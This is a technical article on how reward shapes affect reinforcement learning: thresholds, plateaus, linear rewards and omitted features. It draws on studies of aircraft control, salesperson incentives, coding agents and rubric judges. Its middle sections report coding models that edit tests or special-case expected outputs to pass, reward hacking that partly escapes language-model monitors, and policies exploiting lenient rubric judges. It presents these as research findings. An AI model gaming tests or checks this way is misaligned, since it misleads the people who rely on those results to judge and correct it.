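The reward model received 30 features, and each oracle used only some of them. The learning algorithm therefore had to find the relevant features as well as suitable thresholds.

After each of 200 flights, the oracle compared the new flight with some earlier ones, up to a total of 1,000 comparisons. The algorithm then built a new tree in four stages. It first used the Bradley-Terry model to estimate a score for every flight, with higher scores for flights the oracle preferred more often. It then spread each score evenly over the flight's timesteps and set each leaf's reward to the average over its timesteps. If one flight scored 40 over 20 timesteps and another scored 10 over 20, a leaf with three timesteps from the first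 and one from the second would have a reward of (3 × 2 + 0.5)/4 = 1.625. Every state in a good flight therefore receives credit, including the bad ones.

In the third stage, the algorithm grew the tree from a single leaf. It tried every feature and every threshold midway between neighbouring observed values, kept the split that left the fewest comparisons wrongly predicted, and repeated the search until no split helped or the tree had 100 leaves. (An older version chose the split that most reduced the variance of the scores within leaves.) Finally, the algorithm pruned the tree by merging leaves, with a small penalty for each leaf that remained. The finished trees had about 20 leaves.

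A planner flew the jet by looking ten actions ahead with a learned model of the jet's dynamics, carrying out the first action of the best sequence, and then planning again. For comparison, Bewley and colleagues ran the same procedure with a neural reward model.

The regret ratio measures performance. A ratio of 0 means the planner did as well with the learned reward as with the oracle's own formula, and a ratio of 1 means it did no better than random flying. The table gives the median of ten runs, with the best run in brackets.

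| Task | Neural network | Tree, splits chosen by comparisons | Tree, splits chosen by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 (−0.010) | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.284 (0.158) |
| Chase | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.126 (0.065) |
| Land | 0.014 (−0.030) | 0.050 (0.011) | 0.062 (0.010) |

The neural networks had the lowest median regret on every task, but the better trees were close behind on Chase and Land. Negative ratios mean that the planner did better with the learned reward than with the true one, possibly because the learned reward was easier to plan with. The gap between trees and networks was widest on Follow, where the true reward is linear and a piecewise-constant reward can only approximate it. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap narrows as the true reward becomes less linear, but say this needs further testing. On Follow and Land, the better trees predicted the oracle's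 comparisons more accurately than the neural networks did, but the planner flew worse with them. Razin and colleagues also found that a more accurate reward model is not always better to optimise.

Bewley and colleagues' best tree for Chase had a threshold at the correct altitude, 50, and gave low rewards below it. Over 500 flights, the planner kept the jet narrowly above the threshold and crossed it in only eight (1.6%). The designer wanted this behaviour, even though it looks like boundary exploitation, because the true reward has the same threshold and no bonus for flying higher. A designer who wanted fewer crossings could raise the tree's threshold to 60. The evidence behind the learned threshold was also easy to trace. The low-altitude leaf contained 30 timesteps from four flights. In all 49 comparisons between one of these flights and a flight that visited the neighbouring leaf, the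 oracle preferred the flight that stayed out of the low-altitude leaf.

The tree handled distance less well. The ideal distance was 20, but the tree's lowest distance threshold was 43.3, so its distance rules did not distinguish 43 from 20, or from a collision. By the oracle's formula, a jet that stopped just below that threshold would score about 23 points less per timestep than one at the ideal distance. Bewley and colleagues suspect that the data contained too few comparisons to reveal the difference. Yet the planner's regret ratio with this tree was slightly negative, so the misplaced threshold did no measurable harm overall. The tree also penalised moving away from the other jet, which may have helped guide the planner closer.

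One leaf's reward was plainly wrong. The leaf covered distances greater than 73, and its reward came from a single timestep of the eighth-best flight in the dataset. The algorithm had spread that flight's high score over all its timesteps, including this one. A planner that could stay in the leaf would receive a high reward for failing to chase. The low regret implies that the planner did not do this often, but a leaf with little data can create an exploit even when the rest of the tree is sound.

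### Thresholds on a running total

The aircraft trees scored each second of flight separately. Many pass/fail rewards instead depend on a total at the end, and an agent that can see the running total has more ways to exploit the threshold.

*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's (2016) Nobel lecture, discusses a case in which a step-shaped reward works almost perfectly. The economist James Mirrlees considered a worker who chooses a level of effort once, and whose output is that effort plus normally distributed noise. The employer pays a fixed wage for output above a cutoff and punishes output below it. By lowering the cutoff and making the punishment harsher, the employer can get as close as it likes to the result it could achieve if it could observe effort. Very low output is overwhelming evidence of low effort, so a hard-working employee is almost never punished. The argument requires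 that the employer can make the punishment as severe as it likes.

The scheme performs poorly if the worker learns something before deciding how hard to work. Holmström gives the example of a salesperson with a monthly target. Near the end of a month, a salesperson who is far below the target, or has already reached it, gains by moving sales into the next month. Suppose ten sales in a month earn a bonus of 1,000, and a salesperson could make 13 sales this month and 7 the next. Delaying three sales earns two bonuses instead of one for the same total sales. With a commission of 100 per sale, the delay would gain nothing. The bonus also distorts effort within the month. On the last day, one more sale earns 1,000 for someone with nine sales and nothing for someone with eight or ten.

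*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1987) turned the argument into a theorem. In the simplest version, the worker makes one sale or none in each period, and chooses how hard to work each time knowing all past sales. The employer can base pay on the whole history in any way. The best contract still offers the same base pay and the same bonus per sale in every period, so total pay is a linear function of total sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute this result partly to the worker's wide choice of strategies, which makes it possible to exploit complicated nonlinear contracts.

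The theorem needs strong assumptions. The worker's utility must be exponential, which means that attitudes to risk do not change with wealth, and effort must have a financial cost. Under these assumptions, past luck does not affect the worker's next decision. If there are several kinds of events, the best pay is linear in the number of events of each kind, but not necessarily in profit. It is linear in profit if the employer can observe only profit.

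Like Barron and colleagues' case for linear contracts, the theorem concerns an employer who pays wages, so it does not prove that linear rewards are best for training. The salesperson's trick requires only a threshold on a total, a way to see progress, and actions that move results from one period to another. A coding agent that can run its tests several times meets the first two conditions. It usually can't move results to a later period, but it can change its approach after honest attempts fail.

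### Coding models and pass/fail tests

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often coding models pass tests by unintended routes. They altered the tests in two existing benchmarks to contradict the written task. One kind of alteration changed a single expected output, and another added a check that conflicted with an existing one. They told the models to follow the written task, so any passing solution violated that instruction. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognised the tests and returned the expected results.

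The experiment tested already-trained models on tasks they could pass only by cheating, so they probably cheated more often than they would on ordinary tasks. The table gives results for GPT-5, a leading model at the time. SWE-bench contains realistic tasks in large codebases, and LiveCodeBench contains shorter programming problems.

| Altered tests | Condition | Tasks on which GPT-5 cheated |
|---|---|---|
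| SWE-bench, one output changed | Strict instructions | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting checks | Looser instructions | 66% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting checks | Strict instructions | 54% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting checks | Option to stop and alert a person | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting checks | Loose instructions | 92% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting checks | Strict instructions | 1% |
| LiveCodeBench, one output changed | Strict instructions | 2.9% |

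Every row has a pass/fail step as its target, yet the rate ranges from 1% to 92%. The step makes the exploit possible, but instructions, the type of task and the available alternatives strongly affect how often a model uses it. Models also differed under the same conditions. The option to stop reduced the cheating rate of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

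Repeated attempts with feedback about failed tests raised the average cheating rate across models from 33% to 38% and the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models become more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero but hurt performance on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them and preserved honest performance, but models could still tailor their code to the tests they saw.

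Similar exploits appear during training. *Maco-RL* (2026), which presents a method for training AI agents, reports that models sometimes earned rewards by retrieving existing solutions left in the coding environment. The resulting code could be correct, but the models had not solved the problem themselves. The developers removed the leaked solutions and protected the test files. *The Verification Horizon* warns that such cleaning is not enough, because policies may find new shortcuts as they improve, and recommends monitoring how an agent reaches its solution. But in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, language-model monitors detected 86–89% of cheating attempts on the LiveCodeBench tasks and only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench ones.

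*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that patches exploits as they appear. In 20 controlled experiments with GRPO, the system repaired the environment while training continued. It left the reward for each exploiting attempt unchanged so that the policy had no incentive to hide the exploit. The cumulative rate of reward hacking fell from 36.9% to 0.06%, and the share of held-out tasks that the policy solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from 21.7% to 46.7%. The repairs corrected which programs could pass without making the reward smoother. This is strong evidence that the contents of the passing cell, and not the step shape alone, caused most of the hacking.

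Faulty tests are hard to find and repair. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* describes a repair process that adds tests to block known exploits. A language-model judge classified seven exploitable tasks as fixed, but running the new tests showed that only one was. A missed fault may affect more than the coding task. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that reward hacking learned in production coding environments can generalise to broader misalignment.

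### Rubrics

Rubrics extend pass/fail judgements to tasks without a single correct answer, such as medical advice. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and science questions. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked both against a panel of three more capable models. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected.

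With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Before training, the weak judge had wrongly credited only about 10% of the medical criteria. The two measures have different denominators, but selection should produce this contrast because training reinforces answers that receive undeserved credit. Mahmoud and colleagues saw a similar rise when they trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters on the medical questions. Each configuration was trained only once, so the results do not show how much they would vary by chance.

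About 36% of the mistaken credits involved criteria with several parts. For example, a criterion might require an answer to name a drug and its dosage, and the judge would accept the drug name alone. The real threshold was therefore lower than the written one, and the policy earned full credit for meeting only part of the criterion. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or did not support. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training.

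Even accurate verdicts did not ensure better answers. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

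Mahmoud and colleagues trace this result to what the rubrics measured. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the total weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share met in the second group fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became longer and contained more false claims. The evidence is correlational, but the incentive is clear, because briefly mentioning one more listed item can earn a whole step of reward and making an unlisted error doesn't reduce the reward.

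The steps in the reward cause only part of this problem. If the judge scored each criterion from 0 to 10, a passing mention might earn less, but errors that no criterion covers would still go unpenalised. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training, which could address both misplaced thresholds and missing criteria.

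## Flat regions: what moves a policy when the reward does not

A step-shaped reward is flat almost everywhere, so most small changes in behaviour do not affect it. Flat-region indifference means that the reward gives no reason to prefer one behaviour to another with the same score. This is harmful mainly because penalties, chance and the training process itself keep moving the policy, and the reward does not correct the movement.

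### Plateaus and ignored dimensions

A plateau is a range of a feature over which the score stays the same. In the toy example, the three-leaf tree gives a reward of 8 to every length from 1.5 to 10. An ignored dimension is a feature that does not enter the reward at all. If x stands for the features that do enter it and z for one that does not, then

r(x, z) = r(x, z′) for every x and every pair of values z and z′.

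A test that checks only a program's outputs, for example, ignores how readable the code is.

A designer can shorten a plateau by adding a threshold, such as a new leaf for lengths above 4, if there are data to show what its value should be. Extra thresholds on length would do nothing for an ignored dimension such as factual accuracy, which the designer would have to measure first. A plateau also has edges that limit how far the policy can drift without losing reward, whereas an ignored feature can drift to any value. (If an ignored feature competes with a rewarded one for time or money, the optimiser has a positive reason to cut it, which is worse than indifference.)

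In the toy example, a policy that spreads its answers evenly over the top leaf always receives the full reward of 8, but its average true quality is the integral of 6x − x² from 1.5 to 10, divided by 8.5, which is about −4.6. Because the reward is flat across the leaf, a tiny added term can determine where the optimiser ends up. A tiny penalty per unit of length sends it to 1.5, while a bonus of a thousandth of a point per unit sends it to 10, where true quality is −40.

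### Where the policy goes

A KL penalty preserves the starting policy's proportions within a flat region, because at the KL optimum the ratio between the probabilities of two answers changes only if their rewards differ. This follows from the formula in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. It protects the policy only if bad answers already made up a small share of the policy's answers in that region. Suppose the starting policy writes answers of length 1 80% of the time, length 3 15% of the time and length 9 5% of the time. Their true qualities are 5, 9 and −27, and the tree gives them rewards of 5, 8 and 8. As the penalty loosens, the policy moves towards 0% length 1, 75% length 3 and 25% length 9. The average reward rises from 5.6 towards 8, while the average true quality falls from 4 towards zero. Answers of length 9 become up to five times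 as common because they share a leaf with the good answers of length 3.

Without a penalty, the optimum is even less useful for predicting where the policy will go. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that under a right-or-wrong reward, every distribution over correct answers is equally optimal, including one that always gives the same answer. The distribution the policy reaches then depends on the path of training, which tends to favour answers the policy already gives often.

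A simple policy shows why. Give each answer y its own parameter θ_y, and make its probability π(y) proportional to e^θ_y. Gradient ascent on the expected reward changes each parameter at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − average reward).

Suppose answers A and B both pass, with starting probabilities of 20% and 10%, and a third answer fails. The average reward is 0.3, so A's parameter rises at a rate of 0.14 and B's at 0.07, although their rewards are equal. If the parameters keep following the gradient until 99% of answers pass, A's probability reaches 92.5% and B's falls to 6.5%, so the ratio between them grows from 2 to about 14.

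*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces this loss of variety to the objective of maximising expected reward, and describes the KL penalty as only opposing it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability. This leads to a policy that produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards, so two answers with equal rewards would be equally common.

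A KL penalty may also fail to preserve variety if the policy is too simple to represent the KL optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied bigram models, which choose each symbol based only on the one before, under a KL-regularised objective with a valid-or-invalid reward. For all eight randomly generated base models, validity approached 100% and the variety of outputs collapsed when the reward had a large weight. A bigram model fitted to match the target distribution came much closer to it but produced valid outputs only 43% of the time on average. A model this limited has to trade validity against variety, and the reward depends only on validity. Language models are far more flexible, so the trade-off may be milder for them.

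### Groups in which every answer scores the same

If all eight answers in a group pass, or all eight fail, GRPO gets no training signal from the reward. Its advantage formula gives zero divided by zero, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual convention of setting every advantage in the group to zero.

For mixed groups, *SPPO* (2026) derives the advantages from the share of answers that pass, p:

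pass: +√((1 − p)/p), fail: −√(p/(1 − p)).

If one answer in eight passes, it gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. If seven pass, they get +0.38 each and the one failure gets −2.65. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare success, whether the policy solved the problem or stumbled on an exploit.

A group is flat with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, where p is now the policy's pass rate on the prompt. That is less than 1% when the policy passes half the time, 43% when it passes 90% of the time, and 92% when it passes 99% of the time. The same figures apply to failure rates, so the policy learns little from very easy or very hard problems. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that rewards given only at the end of an answer can provide a weak learning signal.

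The KL penalty still applies when the advantage is zero. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* collected 190 mathematics problems on which a 1.5-billion-parameter model had either succeeded in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. The advantages vanished on these problems and the KL penalty dominated the updates, so training on them mainly held the policy near its starting point. Training on other prompts can still change the answers to these problems, because the same network produces all the answers. If the change makes the answers worse without altering their pass/fail result, the reward will not reverse it.

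Mixed groups also move the policy along dimensions the reward ignores. The version of GRPO in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If the only passing answer in a group happens to contain a pointless digression, training reinforces the digression along with the solution. Over many groups, these effects should roughly cancel out if digressions are unrelated to passing, but a finite run can leave the policy with habits that the reward does not favour.

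When a group's answers are equally good, exactly flat rewards are safer than nearly flat ones. In GRPO, two answers with rewards of 0.500 and 0.501 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if their rewards were 0 and 1. A neural reward model rarely gives exactly equal scores, so GRPO can turn the model's smallest errors into full-sized training signals.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

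Policy-gradient training can slow down even if no two scores are equal. Razin and colleagues analyse the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to outputs sampled from the current policy. If it is low on average over the training prompts, the objective is nearly flat around the starting policy. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

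(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer, other things being equal. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy, and it does not depend on the reward model's accuracy. The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient shrinks with the variance, then shows that the higher derivatives shrink too, so the gradient cannot recover quickly during training.

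For a pass/fail reward, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that an answer passes. The variance peaks at 0.25, when half of the answers pass, and is only about 0.0001 for a policy that passes once in 10,000 attempts.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and used a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five proxies on ArmoRM's preferences, each with a different mix of pairs from the policy's own outputs and from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A sixth proxy kept ArmoRM's ranking of every output but moved the scores closer together. They normalised all the reward models to a common scale before comparing them.

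| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% policy outputs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% policy outputs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% policy outputs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% policy outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Same ranking as ArmoRM, less separation | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
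| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the perfectly accurate proxy raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's outputs and 0.94 for a measure that averaged variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was deliberately made both accurate and flat, so the negative correlation does not mean that accuracy is harmful in general.

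The advantage of the less accurate models was also temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall because of reward hacking. In a second experiment, with four public reward models and several starting policies, the least accurate model produced the highest variance and the largest rise in proxy reward for every policy, but not a higher true reward. A steeper reward speeds up learning, but whether the policy learns the right thing depends on the reward model's accuracy. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy.

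The theorem concerns plain gradient ascent on the expected reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores within each group, so it would cancel the effect of shrinking all the scores by the same factor, but it cannot distinguish between responses that have the same score.

### The brick that the robot turned over

In robotics, an agent may never reach the edge of a flat region by chance. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. With a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise, the arm never learned the task because random movements were very unlikely to produce a stack.

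The researchers filled in the plateau with rewards for partial progress. The arm earned 0.125 for reaching the first brick, 0.25 for grasping it (raising it at least 3 cm above the table) and 1 for stacking it. With only the grasping and stacking rewards, the arm slowly learned to grasp. Adding the reaching reward made it learn faster, but it still did not progress beyond grasping. It learned the whole task only after the researchers also added terms that rose smoothly as the gripper approached the first brick and as that brick approached the second.

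While designing these rewards, Popov and colleagues found that the arm sometimes flipped the brick because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on it. The reward was meant to detect lifting by measuring the height of that point. If the point is on the underside, turning the brick over raises the point without lifting the whole brick. The reward ignored the brick's orientation, so a flipped brick could earn the same reward as a lifted one. Measuring the height of the brick's lowest point would close this loophole without changing the reward's step shape.

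Two other failures involved plateaus. Any grasp earned the same reward, so the arm sometimes learned a grip that was unsuitable for stacking. In other cases it held on to the brick, because stacking it meant losing the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward.

Popov and colleagues also found a way to train the arm without rewarding partial progress. They started each attempt at a random point along a successful run by an already-trained controller, so the arm often began close to a stack and now reached states where the otherwise flat reward changed. With only the original reward for stacking, all ten arms trained this way learned the task, after the equivalent of less than an hour of practice on 16 robots.

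### Why guessing never loses

Right-or-wrong grading gives a confident error and an honest "I don't know" the same score, 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such grading encourages hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random from 365 dates. When the researchers asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

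The true reward differs between an error and an abstention, because an error can mislead the user and an abstention usually does not. A grader that gives both the same score is flat where the true reward differs. Under that grader, a guess may score higher than an abstention and cannot score lower, much like the gamble on a pass mark.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini higher, although it made almost four times as many errors. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess every time, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower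 accuracy in the first test therefore reflected its abstentions rather than a lack of knowledge.

A developer who keeps the model version with the highest benchmark accuracy is running best-of-n over models, even though benchmarks do not train a model directly. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed use right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for abstaining. The same grading is standard as a reward in training for mathematics and other reasoning tasks.

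### Penalties, partial credit and stated confidence

The oldest remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. With a penalty L, a guess that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). Guessing is therefore worthwhile above 50% confidence with a penalty of 1, above 75% with a penalty of 3 and above 90% with a penalty of 9. Giving abstentions partial credit of L/(1 + L), with no penalty for errors, creates the same incentive. The two schemes differ only in offset and scale, so GRPO would compute identical advantages from them.

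Kalai and colleagues used the frontier models of early 2026 to test how such scoring affects whether a simple safeguard is worth using. The model answers twice, compares its answers and abstains if they disagree. The table gives average scores on SimpleQA when the question did not mention the scoring rule.

| Model | No penalty | No penalty, with safeguard | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 1, with safeguard |
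|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The safeguard raises every score when there is a penalty, but lowers every score when there is none. The researchers also recommend stating the rule in the question so that a model can adjust to it. With a penalty of 1, this raised GPT-5's score without the safeguard from 0.05 to 0.18. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to abstain from every question. Telling a model about a penalty therefore appears to be a weak substitute for training it to judge its own confidence.

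*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) changes the training reward itself, giving 1 for either a correct answer or an abstention and 0 for an error. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with this reward abstained on 55% of questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22% to 40%, and its overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. However, the reward creates a new tie between abstaining and answering correctly. A policy that abstained on every question would get full marks, so something other than this reward must have kept the model answering.

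Partial credit for abstaining avoids both ties. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The designer still has to choose a single confidence threshold for all users and questions.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid that choice by asking the model to state its confidence q, between 0 and 1, along with its answer. The reward is

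c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. A wrong answer now earns 0 if the model gives it no confidence and −1 if it gives it full confidence. For an answer with a probability p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². It is highest when q = p, where it equals p², so the model gains by stating its confidence honestly and by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

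Not every scoring rule for forecasts works here. The logarithmic score, for example, is log q for a correct answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. If it replaces the Brier term, an honest answer with p = 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0. Damani and colleagues attribute this problem to the logarithmic score being unbounded.

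A 7-billion-parameter model trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, reached 63.0% accuracy with the right-or-wrong reward and 62.1% with the Brier term. Its calibration error, roughly the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.37 with the right-or-wrong reward and 0.03 with the Brier term. On six other datasets, the original model's calibration error averaged 0.40. Right-or-wrong training raised it to 0.46, and training with the Brier term lowered it to 0.21. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach to confidence that the model states during its reasoning as well as in its final answer.

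The right-or-wrong model did not state its confidence during training, so stated confidence could not affect its reward. Its calibration errors of 0.37 and 0.46 are the same as those of a model with equal accuracy that claims complete certainty about every answer. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The Brier term can also restore a training signal to flat groups, such as eight wrong answers to a hard question. A wrong answer with 90% confidence earns −0.81 and one with 20% confidence earns −0.04, so the policy can learn to be less confident. Good calibration does not make the answers correct, though. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that is always wrong and always reports zero confidence has a calibration error of zero.

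## Linear rewards: extremes and neglected features

If x₁ to x_d are the features of a behaviour and w₁ to w_d are their weights, a linear reward has the form

r(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d.

Unlike a pass/fail reward, a linear reward never levels off, because the thousandth unit of a feature adds as much reward as the first. The optimiser therefore keeps increasing the feature until something outside the reward stops it, such as a budget, a maximum length or a KL penalty.

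### Why the optimum is at a corner

Suppose that the outside limits are also linear, like a total budget and a minimum for each feature, and that they leave a bounded region of possible behaviours. Such a region is a polytope, the counterpart of a polygon in any number of dimensions. Every point x in it is a weighted average of its corners c₁ to c_m, with weights λ₁ to λ_m that are never negative and add up to 1. Because the reward is linear,

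r(x) = λ₁ r(c₁) + … + λ_m r(c_m).

An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so no point has a higher reward than the best corner. If two neighbouring corners share the highest reward, every point on the edge between them has that reward too.

Pushing a feature to its extreme is not always harmful. In OpenAI's rule-based safety rewards, the features were probabilities, so an optimiser could at most raise the probability of "contains a short apology" to 1. The harm comes from features that can keep rising past the point the designer wants.

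### A 1% error in a weight

Let a and b be the hours that a system spends on two parts of a task, with a + b ≤ 10, and let the true value be √a + √b. Both parts have diminishing returns, so the best choice is the even split (5, 5), which has a true value of 4.47. A linear proxy of 1.01a + b is highest at the corner (10, 0), where the true value is only 3.16. The proxy score is half a per cent higher at that corner than at the even split (10.1 against 10.05), but the true value is 29% lower. With a weight of 0.99 on a, the proxy's maximum would move to the opposite corner, (0, 10). With equal weights, every way of dividing the ten hours would get the same proxy score.

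The same error does almost no harm when the reward has the right curvature. The maximum of 1.01√a + √b is at about (5.05, 4.95), where the true value is only about 0.001% below the best possible. With a linear reward, a small error in a weight can cause a large error in behaviour.

This happens only when two corners have nearly equal proxy reward. If the proxy were 2a + b, a 1% error in either weight would still leave (10, 0) as the best corner. Weight errors under a linear reward tend to have either no effect or a large one, so a designer who tests a few small changes to the weights and sees no difference may still be close to weights that would move the optimum to another corner.

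One defence is to optimise for the worst plausible weights. Suppose the designer knows only that the weights are 1 + e and 1 − e, with e somewhere between −0.1 and 0.1. The lowest score that a plan could receive is then

a + b − 0.1 × |a − b|,

which is highest at the even split. (Taking the minimum over several reward models, as some ensembles do, puts a similar bend in the score.)

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, applied this idea to reinforcement learning. They trained an agent against the worst set of non-negative weights among those whose reward has a given correlation with the proxy on a reference policy's behaviour. One test used a simulated pandemic, where the proxy covered infections, the level of restrictions and the smoothness of policy changes. The true reward also included political cost, weighted as heavily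 as infections.

The agent had the highest worst-case reward of the methods tested when only the weights of the proxy's features were uncertain. Its performance declined when Liu, Sun and Zheng evaluated it on the true reward's features, some of which it had never seen. The performance of a version that did not assume linear rewards declined very little. Hedging over weights is therefore a poor defence against a missing feature.

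### The line in the toy example

The least-squares line through the toy example's three training points is 0.33 + 4x. It ranks all three correctly, with errors of at most 0.67. Maximising it leads the optimiser to the maximum length, x = 10, where the proxy reward is 40.3 and the true quality is −40.

A fixed penalty per unit of length cannot make the best length, 3, the unique optimum. With a penalty of c per unit, the total is 0.33 + (4 − c)x, which is still a straight line, so the optimiser chooses a length of 10 when c is below 4 and 0 when c is above 4. Under the reward tree, even a tiny penalty moved the optimiser from a length of 10 to 1.5.

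A KL penalty can stop the policy partway. Suppose the starting policy's lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and ignore the limits on length. The KL optimum multiplies the probability density at each length x by a factor proportional to e^(4x/β). This moves the mean to 2 + 4/β and leaves the standard deviation at 1. If the new mean is m, the average true quality is 6m − m² − 1.

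| β | Mean length | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2 | 8.3 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 12.3 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 16.3 | 7 |
| 1 | 6 | 24.3 | −1 |

True quality rises and then falls as the penalty loosens, and only β determines where the policy stops. The proxy's slope is 4 at every length, so it doesn't indicate when the policy has passed the peak in true quality.

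### Leaving features out

Giving a feature no weight is more serious than giving it the wrong weight. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analysed a proxy that covers only some of the things people value. In their model, a state of the world has L attributes, and true utility rises with each of them. Limited resources restrict which combinations are possible, and each attribute has a minimum. The proxy depends on fewer than L attributes, and the AI system gradually changes the world until the proxy approaches its highest possible value.

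Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Utility is highest when each attribute is 5, for a total of 20. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The reward is then highest when those two are each √50, about 7.1, and the other two are zero, so total utility is only 14.1.

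Their simulation began with high diversity and well-being. Total utility rose at first, because the rewarded attributes started low and were worth improving, but it later fell, whichever two attributes the designers chose to reward.

Their Theorem 1 covers any continuous proxy that strictly increases in each attribute it includes. If the state settles under such a proxy, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could reduce an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one. That would increase the proxy, so the state would not have been optimal.

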